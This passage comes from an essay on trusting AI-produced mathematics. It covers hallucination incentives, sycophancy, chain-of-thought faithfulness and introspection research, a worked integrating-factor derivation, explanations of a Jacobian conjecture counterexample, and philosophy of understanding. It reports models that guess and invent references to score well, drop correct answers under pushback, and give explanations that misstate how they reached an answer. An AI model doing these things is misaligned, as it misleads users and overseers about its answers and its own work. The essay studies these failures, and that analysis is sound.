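Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare producing valid statements with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid, and show that any model can serve as a sorter. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. On a test made up half of valid statements and half of false ones,

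model's error rate ≥ 2 × sorter's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the sorter rejects every date. It correctly rejects the false dates but also rejects the true one, so its error rate is 1/2. Here δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is slightly higher.

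A model can do better on facts that follow a pattern, such as the rules of calculus, than on arbitrary ones, such as a birthday or the number of a table in an engineering handbook. This may be why ChatGPT could give a correct beam formula with a false reference, though Kalai and colleagues did not study that case.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't remove the problem because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above one half. The researchers want the main benchmarks to change their scoring in this direction. *Nature* published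 a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that scored an admission of uncertainty as highly as a right answer. On one set of factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so most of its answers were still wrong.

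*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that scoring only amplifies a baseline rate of hallucination that other limits guarantee. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* holds that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. Both can be right, since a model that declines to answer does not agree with the truth but asserts nothing false. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's lack of knowledge and its incentive to answer anyway, but do not separate them by experiment. Either could explain the false reference to Table 27.

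A reward for guessing also doesn't explain why a model abandons a correct answer. Training on human ratings is a more likely cause, because raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

### When the model takes its answer back

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model may change its answer. The model may abandon a right answer when a user objects without offering new information, or correct a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Someone who doesn't know the right answer may not be able to tell which has happened.

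Experiments have found different effects from a bare objection. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that it makes models give up right answers without correcting wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that it can prompt genuine correction if the model has room to reason before replying. The effect also depends on the model. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 tests on eleven frontier models, comparing each challenge with an otherwise identical conversation without it. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work.

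A retraction is weak evidence that an answer was wrong unless the user knows how often the model withdraws right answers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and that when challenged the model withdraws 40% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. It then withdraws 320 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so about 73% of the withdrawn answers were right.

If the model withdraws μ after the user has completed the exactness check, the withdrawal does not change the algebra. The user should look again only if the model points to a particular line of the check, and then only to see whether that line is correct.

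### Whether people notice

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1 to basic physics questions, two right and two wrong. The students rejected a right solution more often (16 of 76 judgements, 21.1%) than they accepted a wrong one (6 of 76, 7.9%), although some who accepted a wrong solution reported high confidence. Students who used AI more often did somewhat worse (a rank correlation of −0.36). This is slight evidence because the study covered only one university and four questions. The questions were also multiple-choice, and many of the students could have answered them without help, whereas few people could judge an integrating factor like μ by reading a rationale.

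The researchers also asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 mechanics questions a hundred times. It answered eleven correctly every time. But on two others it chose the same wrong option in all hundred trials, so asking again would not have exposed those errors.

### Judging the next answer

One verified factor is little evidence that the same model's next formula will be correct. Even a model that is right only 30% of the time has a three in ten chance of getting its first answer right. Concluding, at the usual 5% significance level, that the model is right more than 90% of the time would take 29 correct answers in a row, and the conclusion would apply only to questions of the same kind.

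It is hard to know in advance which questions are of the same kind, because difficulty for people is a poor guide. *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026) describes a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit:

ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320.

The blogger found seven solutions by hand, while ChatGPT missed some. A newer version found all seven. One commenter wrote that Claude had proved nontrivial theorems but kept confusing a disk with an interval. The amount of computation a system uses is not a reliable sign that its answer is correct either. Scientific American reports that some teams of models ran up almost $1,000 in charges on a hard mathematics problem and still got it wrong.

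### Refusing to use such a source

Someone might refuse to use a model for mathematics at all because of these errors. Most people would stop consulting a colleague who invented references and defended false theorems. Checking takes time, and a persuasive wrong answer can waste a lot of it. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 post by the LessWrong user eggsyntax, warns that far more people have wrongly believed they had made a discovery with a model than have made one.

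The same post nevertheless argues against dismissing an idea because a model helped produce it, since an idea's validity depends on its content. This reply is convincing for the integrating factor because the user can test the formula without believing anything the model says. Ruling out a wrong formula takes half a page of algebra, and a right one may save a long search. The comparison with the colleague is about testimony, so it no longer applies once the user has tested the formula.

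But the reply covers only what the user has checked. It does not support a claim that no simpler factor exists, or a reference nobody has looked up. An engineer who verifies the beam formula and then copies "Roark, Table 27" into a report has still published a false statement.

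## Whether the missing derivation can be recovered

A user who asks the model how it found μ = e^(x/y)/(x + y)² may get a page of correct mathematics that leads from the equation to the factor. The user can read it as a reconstruction, which is a derivation worked out after seeing the answer, or as a process account, which is a description of how the model arrived at μ. A reconstruction only has to be sound, and anyone can check its steps. A process account has to match a past computation, which checking the algebra cannot confirm, so the page can be an excellent reconstruction even if the model found μ another way.

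Nobody needs the model's help with the reconstruction, which for the running example takes about a page.

### Deriving the factor

Write the equation as dy/dx = M/N, where M = (x + 1)y and N = x² + x − xy − y², and picture a point moving along a solution curve with horizontal speed N and vertical speed M. As the point moves, any function f(x, y) changes at the rate

D[f] = N f_x + M f_y.

In this notation, the equation that every integrating factor must satisfy becomes

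D[μ]/μ = −(N_x + M_y) = −(3x + 2 − y).

So we want a function for which D[μ] divided by μ is this short polynomial. Powers of polynomials are natural candidates, because D[fⁿ]/fⁿ = n D[f]/f, and for a product of powers these terms simply add up. They help most when f divides D[f], since the quotient is then a polynomial too. Two linear polynomials have this property:

D[y] = (x + 1)y,

D[x + y] = N + M = (1 + x − y)(x + y).

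There are no others, apart from constant multiples. If x + βy + γ divides N + βM, then N + βM must be zero when x = −βy − γ. Substituting gives (β − 1)y² + γ(β + 1)y + γ² − γ, which is zero for every y only if β = 1 and γ = 0.

The formula H = C missed two solutions, the lines y = 0 and x + y = 0. They are solutions because f divides D[f] when f is y or x + y. The rate of change of f is then zero wherever f is zero, so a point that starts on the line f = 0 stays on it.

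Try μ = y^b (x + y)^c first. The powers must satisfy

b(x + 1) + c(1 + x − y) = −3x − 2 + y.

Comparing the coefficients of x gives b + c = −3, but comparing the constants gives b + c = −2, so this form fails. An exponential adds a new term, because D[e^r]/e^r = D[r]. Take r = x/y. Then D[x/y] = N/y − xM/y² = −(x + y), a polynomial even though x/y is a fraction. With μ = e^(ax/y) y^b (x + y)^c the condition becomes

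−a(x + y) + b(x + 1) + c(1 + x − y) = −3x − 2 + y,

and the coefficients of x, of y and of 1 give

−a + b + c = −3, −a − c = 1, b + c = −2.

The first and last equations give a = 1. The middle one then gives c = −2, so b = 0, and these values give μ.

The derivation explains two odd features of the formula. The square on x + y comes from c = −2. The exponent is x/y rather than y/x because D[y/x] = y²(x + y)/x², and no other term in the sum could cancel the x² in the denominator.

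### The Prelle–Singer method

Myra Prelle and Michael Singer published the idea behind this calculation in 1983. They proved that if the solutions of an equation like this one can be written with elementary functions, the equation has an integrating factor that is a product of powers of polynomials. Each of these polynomials divides its own D. A program can therefore list such polynomials up to some degree and solve linear equations for the powers.

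The solution of the running example contains the exponential integral Ei, so the theorem does not apply, and the attempt without an exponential failed. The extension by Duarte and his coauthors that produced μ allows a factor e^r, where r is a ratio of polynomials. At first they assumed from experience that each polynomial p outside the exponential still had to divide D[p]. Duarte, Duarte and da Mota (2018) proved this in *Prelle-Singer Approach and Liouvillian Solutions*, and also proved that D[r] must be a polynomial.

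One of their examples is dy/dx = y² + xy + x − 1. Here N = 1, and the condition is D[μ]/μ = −(x + 2y). The polynomial y + 1 divides D[y + 1], with quotient x + y − 1. Raising y + 1 to the power −2 contributes −2x − 2y + 2, which accounts for the y term and leaves x − 2 as the derivative of the exponent r. So r = x²/2 − 2x, and the integrating factor is e^(x²/2 − 2x)/(y + 1)². The same steps produce both factors, though they look unrelated.

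Some choices remain unexplained. We tried linear polynomials first because they are easy, and they happened to be enough. Prelle and Singer found no limit on the degree that a search might need. *Implementation of the Prelle-Singer Method for 1ODEs*, by Duarte, Duarte and colleagues, describes a Maple package in which the user has to set the highest degree, and a search that fails at one degree may still succeed at the next. By default the package builds the factor from at most seven polynomials, smallest first, a limit its developers chose from experience. The derivation also doesn't explain why this equation has two such lines, when most equations of its kind have none. Already knowing μ helped us find the exponent, and someone who had never seen it might have spent hours on fractions with x + y in the denominator before trying x/y.

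### What the model's own account is worth

If the model gives exactly this derivation when asked, it might have used the method to find the answer, or it might have recalled the published formula and then written out a method that leads to it.

A much simpler sum shows how this can happen. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. It found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. For example, an estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 leave only 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1. That method is a valid proof that 36 + 59 = 95, but it is not how the model found the answer.

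When Claude took the square root of 0.64, the same researchers found the intermediate step it reported, the square root of 64, in its internal computation. For the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When they gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. A user who pastes in μ and asks for a derivation gives a very strong hint, so Claude may work backwards from μ in the same way.

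These findings come from one model from early 2025, and the tracing method captured only part of its computation. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, people took hours to interpret the result. A model's long search for an integrating factor would be far harder to trace.

Other researchers plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it, which avoids the need to examine the model's internals. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asked models 2,116 multiple-choice questions and told them that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small open models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. The models then had to complete a sentence explaining their choice. Three of the four models tested in this part gave the expert's opinion as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

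Eftekharizadeh argues that the explanations' failure to mention the cue doesn't establish that they were invented. The computation that writes the explanation might ignore the cue or might use it without naming it, and the text would be the same either way. Examining the models' internals did not settle the question either. In one model, changing an internal pattern associated with the cue had a large effect, but changing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect.

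*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a related objection about reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The test prompts attributed a different answer to a Stanford professor, and the analysis covered the questions on which the model switched to that answer. The paper argues that the written steps can be faithful without naming the professor, and that a model can mention a hint that did not affect its reasoning, so searching for the word "professor" is a poor measure of faithfulness. Results also vary by model. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a study in which three reasoning models were considerably more faithful than ordinary ones, although the study tried only one type of hint on one benchmark.

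Some evidence suggests that models can report on their own internal states. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers added a pattern representing a concept to the internal activity of Claude models, and the models detected the change more often than chance would explain. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets conditions for counting such a report as introspection, including that the model must detect its state before writing anything about it. The paper also acknowledges that some self-reports are made up.

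Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials to that experiment in which they pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without tampering with its internal activity. Four open models often reported tampering in those trials too, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives opposing evidence. It identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports a change and where it locates the change, when the model has no earlier text to guess from.

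Training can help models report how they make decisions. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to weigh the features of a choice by randomly generated amounts, and the models then reported those weights accurately. But the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a computation as it happened. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), accurate self-report appeared quite suddenly, long after the model had learned to make the decisions. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models trained to explain themselves could track later changes in their behaviour, even though the explanations they were trained on stayed the same.

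Given this evidence, it is too strong to say that a model can never know how it reached an answer. But noticing an artificial disturbance, or reporting the weights behind a simple choice, falls far short of recounting how a formula was found. Without independent evidence, a user should treat the model's derivation of μ as a reconstruction and check it like any other derivation.

A little independent evidence is easy to get. Substituting x = 2s into the running example gives

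2(2s + 1)y ds − (4s² + 2s − 2sy − y²) dy = 0,

which probably appears in no paper, and whose factor is e^(2s/y)/(2s + y)². If a model solves this as readily as the original, it can do more than recite a published formula. That still doesn't establish what it did the first time.

### People have the same trouble

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using shared ideas about what usually leads someone to make them.

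Anthropic explains the addition result similarly. Claude may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to compute them internally without a guide.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the comparison with a later experiment by Johansson and colleagues. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

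If people are this unreliable, it may seem unfair to demand that a model explain how it reached its answer. Mathematicians usually ask each other only for a proof, and a published proof often doesn't show the order in which the writer had the ideas.

People usually leave other evidence of how they reached an answer, such as notebooks, drafts, and colleagues who remember the conversation. The corresponding record for a model is its hidden working, which the company may withhold or delete. A company that kept the model, its settings and its random choices could also repeat the computation exactly, which nobody can do with a person. This would give a complete record of the process, but the record would be almost useless as an explanation because it would consist of billions of multiplications.

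### Explaining the Jacobian counterexample

Mathematicians faced the same problem on a larger scale with Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Within days, several people had explained the map without seeing the model's reasoning.

The map needed explaining because it looks like an enormous coincidence. Its three polynomials have degree at most 7, so the determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant must be zero. That gives 1,329 equations, but three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients to adjust. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that the construction, presented without an explanation, looks like a "massive miracle".

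A symmetry explains much of the coincidence. Replacing x by λx, y by y/λ and z by z/λ² only multiplies the three coordinates of the map by 1/λ², 1/λ and λ. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, show that this symmetry, together with two simple conditions on how z appears, determines exactly which 16 terms the map contains. The determinant of such a map can contain only products of xy and x²z, and counting those of low enough degree gives at most 18 equations in the 16 coefficients, which might well have a solution. The paper does not explain the coefficients' values, and it wrongly describes the two-dimensional conjecture as settled.

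David Speyer's account, which Gao retells, explains the coefficients with a picture. Draw a curve in the plane and all its tangent lines. A point outside a parabola lies on two tangents. For the curve

p = 4w − 3w², q = w² − w³,

a typical point lies on three, if we allow complex numbers. The tangent at w has direction (2, w), so we can send each pair (γ, w) to the point (p + 2γ, q + γw), which lies on that tangent. Three pairs then go to the same typical point, and the Jacobian determinant is 2γ.

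A counterexample needs a constant determinant, so γ has to go. The trick is to bring in a third variable. With u = 1 + xy and γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z, the same substitution that simplified the check, set w = γu and

f₃ = γx, f₂ = (p + 2γ)/(γx), f₁ = (q + γw)/(γx)².

The changes of variable contribute further powers of γ and x to the determinant, and these cancel completely. The divisions are also exact, so f₁ and f₂ are polynomials, and the resulting map is Alpöge's.

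The original announcement gave one set of three points with the same image, but with this picture anyone can produce as many such sets as they like. For example, the tangents through the point (−3, 0) in the plane are those with w³ − 2w² − 3w = 0, so w is −1, 0 or 3. We choose f₃ = 1 and work backwards. For w = −1 we have p = −7, so 2γ = −3 + 7 and γ = 2. Then x = 1/2, u = −1/2, y = −3 and z = 18. The other two values of w give (−2/3, 3/2, 117/8) and (1/6, −3, −90), and the map sends all three points to (0, −3, 1).

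Tao took a different route in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He multiplies a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic Q = cs² + dst + et² to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could be L, so three pairs (L, Q) have the same product, up to scaling. Tao keeps only the pairs for which an expression called the resultant equals 1. This guarantees that L and Q have no root in common, so a small change can't make them exchange roots, and nearby pairs have different products.

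That already gives a map which is one-to-one close up but not overall. What remains is to cut the pairs down to a three-dimensional set that is really ordinary space in other coordinates. Tao does so by imposing one linear condition on the cubic. Each such condition has three roots of its own, and the method works only when exactly two of them coincide. In that case the requirements are

a²e − abd + b²c = 1 and ad + bc = 1.

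If a is not zero, the equations can be solved for d and e. If a = 0, they reduce to b²c = 1 and bc = 1. The only solution is b = c = 1, which lets the pieces fit together. Tao checks the rest in coordinates but writes, "I do not have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this miracle".

In *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) later proved a general theorem about when spaces of this kind are ordinary space, and Tao's condition of two equal roots follows from it. He did the work without AI, but he notes that one of the first geometric explanations, which Andy Jiang posted the day after the announcement, also came from AI.

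The most elementary route is in Arno van den Essen's *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Stefan Maubach, a former student of van den Essen, pointed out to him that the third coordinate of Alpöge's map factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). No coordinate of an invertible polynomial map can factor like this, so to find a counterexample it is enough to start with a polynomial that does and find two other coordinates that make the Jacobian determinant a nonzero constant.

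Van den Essen starts with x + x²y + x³z and looks for partners of the form a + bz and c + dz, where a, b, c and d involve only x and y. The determinant is then quadratic in z. Making the z² term vanish suggests b = u³ and d = xu². For u he picks 1 + λxy, and for a and c he picks y² and y multiplied by quadratics in u. The remaining conditions lead to

9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0,

or (3λ + 2)² = 0, so λ = −2/3. The determinant comes out as −1/9, and rescaling the variables turns the map into Alpöge's.

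A good undergraduate could carry out each step, and van den Essen openly says that many of them are guesses. Whenever he has a choice, he makes what he calls the simplest one. He also admits that he at first assumed a partner for such a polynomial was too much to hope for. Knowing that a counterexample existed, and what its third coordinate looked like, made the attempt worthwhile. The paper therefore shows how someone could have found the map, but not that anyone would have, and it is no evidence about what Claude did.

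Others asked Claude itself. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, the forum user SonOfLilit gave the finished map to one copy of Claude Fable and asked it for instructions that would lead a second copy to the map without giving it away. The first copy added hints when the second failed and removed some when it succeeded easily. The remaining hints include working in three dimensions and looking for a map that sends three points, rather than two, to the same point. This produced a route that worked, but the first copy wrote every hint already knowing the answer.

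### What is lost with the original path

When an answer comes without a derivation, the loss people mention most is a method for finding more results. In both cases here, that method turned out to be recoverable. The Prelle–Singer steps work on other equations. Gallagher published an infinite family of Jacobian counterexamples the day after the announcement, and Gao extended the tangent construction to every dimension above two. But these recoveries took many capable people working on a famous problem, and a working formula for an obscure equation may not attract anyone to do the same.

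Chuma and colleagues report Tao's concern that this is becoming common. The person who prompted the model can't answer questions about the result or give a talk on it, so there are fewer seminars and collaborations. Chuma and colleagues also quote Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, as saying that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem".

Failed attempts are harder to recover, because the derivation can be reconstructed without them. Van den Essen could immediately rule out one idea, pairing x + x²y with a second polynomial in two dimensions, because Magnus had proved in 1955 that a two-dimensional counterexample can't have a coordinate of prime degree. If Claude tried and rejected a hundred other kinds of map before finding this one, a list of them might have saved others from trying them again. The list would also help to estimate how often such searches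 succeed. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the map came from the first attempt or the ten-thousandth.

Credit also depends on how the result was found. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map. The announcement can't credit anyone whose published idea the model may have used, because nobody knows whether it used one. In June 2026, sixteen researchers had called for standards of transparency and attribution in the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (Fortune, 2026).

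It is not difficult to record who asked what, which model answered, and what that model had already seen. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), by C. D. Long, concerns a problem related to the Jacobian conjecture. It states that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro produced the four-variable example with no human help after the first prompt, which mentioned the Jacobian result, and that Claude Fable 5 found the three-variable example after seeing the four-variable one. Long takes responsibility for all the mathematics. The note doesn't explain how either model reached its formula.

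## What it takes to understand the result

A colleague who hears from a careful mathematician that μ = e^(x/y)/(x + y)² is an integrating factor for the running example knows that it works. Anyone who follows the half page of algebra knows this without taking anybody's word for it. Using the factor means integrating μP, which brings in the function Ei, and remembering to add the lines y = 0 and y = −x. A student with a good table of integrals could do that without checking the factor. All of these people might still be unable to explain why the factor works.

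Someone who has a correct answer but no explanation lacks what philosophers call "understanding why", and philosophers disagree about what this consists of. Three imaginary people illustrate the disagreement. Anna has only checked that the integrating factor works. Ben has also read the Prelle–Singer derivation, in which D[f] is the rate at which a function f changes along a solution curve, and he agrees with every step. Carla has worked with the derivation until she can predict what happens to the factor when she changes the equation.

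### Changing the equation

Replace (x + 1)y in the running example with (x + k)y, and x² + x with x² + kx, where k is any number. The same μ works for every k. Carla can see this without differentiating anything, by collecting the terms that contain k:

[xy dx − (x² − xy − y²) dy] + k(y dx − x dy) = 0.

When k = 1, these two simpler equations add up to the running example. The factor μ makes each of them exact, so it works for any k.

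Anna can reach the same conclusion, with the same certainty, by repeating her half page with the letter k in place of the number. But nothing in her check suggests changing the two coefficients together. If she changes only the first one, to (x + 2)y, the factor fails. The inverse construction that Cheb-Terrab and Roche describe produces infinitely many equations with a chosen factor, so we should expect some changes to leave μ working. But Anna has to guess which changes to try.

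Ben can redo the derivation with k included. D[y]/y becomes x + k, D[x + y]/(x + y) becomes x − y + k, and D[x/y] is still −(x + y) because the terms with k cancel. The powers in μ do not change. Whether he would think to do this depends on what he learned from the page.

If −y² in the second coefficient of the original equation is changed to −2y², the line y = −x is no longer a solution, because the left side on that line is now −x² dx instead of zero. Carla concludes at once that μ fails. The denominator (x + y)² contributes −2D[x + y]/(x + y) to the condition on μ. This term is a polynomial only if y = −x is a solution. Otherwise it leaves a fraction with denominator x + y, which no other term can cancel.

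Anna has to recalculate. She finds that the two sides of the exactness condition differ by μy(y − x)/(x + y), which at (2, 1) has size e²/27, or about 0.274. If she only tests points such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), she will think the factor still works. The calculation shows her that μ fails, but not what to try instead.

Carla looks for the line that has replaced y = −x. It is x + 2y = 0, since

D[x + 2y] = (1 + x − y)(x + 2y).

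D[x/y] is now −(x + 2y), and matching coefficients as in the original derivation gives a new factor,

y e^(x/y)/(x + 2y)³.

If the term is −my², for any whole number m, the same steps give

y^(m − 1) e^(x/y)/(x + my)^(m + 1).

This formula also shows why the denominator of μ is squared in the running example, where m = 1. The exponent of the denominator is m + 1 = 2, and the exponent of y in front is m − 1 = 0, so that factor is 1.

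μ can fail even when both lines are solutions. Suppose the first coefficient is (x + 1)y, as before, and the second is −(x² + 2x − xy + y − y²). Both lines are still solutions, but D[x/y] is now (x + y)(1 − y)/y, and μ fails because nothing cancels the y in the denominator. Someone who predicts the first two cases correctly but gets this one wrong has understood part of why μ works, and may have concluded from those cases that it works whenever the two lines are solutions.

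### Grasping an explanation

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends what he calls the simple view, that understanding why something is so means grasping a correct explanation of it. To show that knowing the explanation is not enough, he imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but cannot see how. That person knows every part of the explanation and still doesn't understand Kepler's laws. A user who has heard that the Prelle–Singer method leads from the equation to μ is in the same position.

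On the simple view, Anna doesn't understand why μ works unless her check counts as an explanation. Ben does if he sees how the steps produce the exponent and the powers. The explanation must also be correct. Strevens denies that young-earth creationists understand how the Grand Canyon formed, however coherent their flood story is and however satisfied they feel. A derivation that reaches the right factor through two sign errors could leave a reader just as satisfied.

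It is harder to say what grasping involves, and Strevens left the question mostly open in 2013. *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) begins with students who get correct answers blindly. One has memorised the formulas for "effective population", a number that biologists put into a simplified model in place of the real population size. This student always picks the right formula but doesn't know why any number other than the real one is needed. Another draws the upward force on a block sliding down a slope where the teacher draws it, because the teacher draws it there, and would put it in the wrong place in an unfamiliar problem. Strevens proposes that we grasp a property to the extent that we can recognise instances of it. For μ, the relevant property of a polynomial f is that it divides D[f]. If Ben can repeat the derivation but doesn't notice that x + y loses this property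 when −y² becomes −2y², his grasp is weak.

### Understanding as ability

Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), treats the abilities as part of understanding. Someone who understands why p is true, because of q, can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words and infer p from q. They can also do this in similar but not identical cases, which is what the changed equations test. Carla passes this test. Ben can follow an explanation and perhaps repeat it, but on Hills's account he falls short of understanding until he can handle the changes himself.

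Other philosophers think knowledge comes before ability. Strevens's survey of the debate lists several who hold that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and Emily Sullivan, who argues that the abilities depend entirely on knowledge. On that view, Carla can predict more than Ben because she knows more facts, such as the way the equation splits into two exact pieces. The two sides disagree about what understanding consists of, though they would usually agree about who has it. The ability has an advantage for a user, because somebody can test it.

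Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, applies the ability view to mathematics as a whole. A teacher who is asked what it means to understand complex analysis will describe the problems a student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. Avigad thinks a theory of understanding only has to describe such abilities and how they depend on one another.

He also quotes Henri Poincaré, who asked whether understanding a proof means checking each step in turn. Poincaré thought most people also want to know why the steps come in this order, and don't feel they have understood if the order seems arbitrary. Ben may feel this way about the moment in the derivation when somebody says "take r = x/y". Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, in *Understanding in mathematics* (2024), argue that understanding a proof amounts to reconstructing the plan behind it. The plan here was to find a function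 r whose D[r] is a polynomial that can balance the others. Once Ben sees this, x/y looks like one candidate among several, and he can ask whether there are more.

### Understanding without knowledge

Anna has knowledge without understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig argued in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) that someone can also have understanding without knowledge. Suppose someone reads an accurate history of how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America and can answer any question about it, but picked the book by luck from a shelf of unreliable ones. Many philosophers would deny that this reader knows the facts, because the reader's beliefs are true only by luck. Kvanvig holds that the reader still understands the facts.

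A model that invents references is something like that shelf, and the user who gets a correct derivation from it is like the lucky reader. But the reader of the history cannot test a date by thinking about it, whereas anyone who understands why each step of a derivation follows has checked the derivation. Once Ben understands why μ works, he also knows that it works, whatever he thinks of the source.

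Catherine Elgin separates understanding from knowledge for another reason. Knowledge has to be true, but scientists understand gases with a false model, in which the molecules exert no forces on each other at a distance. Strevens replies that we should take such a model to mean that these forces make no difference to the result, which can be true. The sentence "the solutions are the curves H = C" is similarly false because it leaves out two lines. Elgin could allow that it still helps a student understand the equation. Strevens could say that it helps only if the student knows where it applies. A problem with the starting value y = 0 at x = 1 would test this.

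### Whether some proofs explain

The simple view needs an account of explanation, and explanations in mathematics can't cite causes. Anna's check proves that μ works, and so would the derivation once written out. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether one proof of a result can explain it while another only shows that it is true.

Avigad gives a good pair. The numbers 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares, 2² + 1² and 3² + 2², and so is their product, 65 = 8² + 1². This always happens, because

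(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²,

as anyone can confirm by multiplying out. Avigad finds that this leaves the result mysterious. The other proof uses the complex numbers a + bi, where i² = −1, and the fact that a² + b² is the product of a + bi and a − bi, called its norm. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the result follows in a line.

The second proof also helps when the question changes. For numbers of the form a² + 2b², the same argument with a + b√−2 shows that the product of two such numbers also has that form. No similar argument works for sums of three squares, because 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 and 5 = 4 + 1 + 0 are both sums of three squares, but their product, 15, is not.

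In 1978, Mark Steiner made this kind of variation the test of an explanatory proof. He required the proof to depend on a characterising property of something in the theorem. If we replace that thing with another of the same family, the proof should either fail at an identifiable place or become a proof of a related theorem. The derivation of μ does well on this test. Changing −y² to −2y² makes it fail at the polynomial x + y, and replacing x + y with x + 2y gives a new integrating factor. For the changed equation, Anna's check shows only that two expressions are unequal.

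Marc Lange uses a different test, which he illustrates with a pocket calculator. If you type three digits that lie in a straight line on the keypad, then type them again in reverse, you get a six-digit number such as 123321 or 753357. All sixteen of these numbers are divisible by 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this but makes it look like a coincidence. However, the digits in every line are evenly spaced, so they can be written as a, a + d and a + 2d, and the six-digit number is then 1221(91a + 10d). Since 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37, the result follows for all sixteen together. On Lange's account, a proof explains a result when the result has a striking feature and the proof traces it to a similar feature of the set-up. Here the striking feature is that one μ works for every k. Anna's algebra with the letter k in effect confirms this case by case, while Carla's splitting of the equation shows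 what the cases share.

In 1987, Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected that some proofs that mathematicians find illuminating fail Steiner's test. One example is the usual proof that a continuous curve passing from below zero to above it must cross zero. They thought that whether a proof explains depends on which question somebody is asking. Mark Zelcer went further, denying that mathematics contains explanations of its own. Lange accepts that explanation depends partly on the audience, because what counts as striking depends on what people notice.

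Whether Anna's answer about the integrating factor is adequate seems to depend on the question. She has worked out the two derivatives and found them equal, which is a fair answer to why multiplying by μ makes the equation exact. It doesn't help explain why the exponent is x/y, or why μ still works after one change to the equation but not another. Users who ask a model "why does this work?" may want either kind of answer, and should probably say which.

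### Deutsch's oracle

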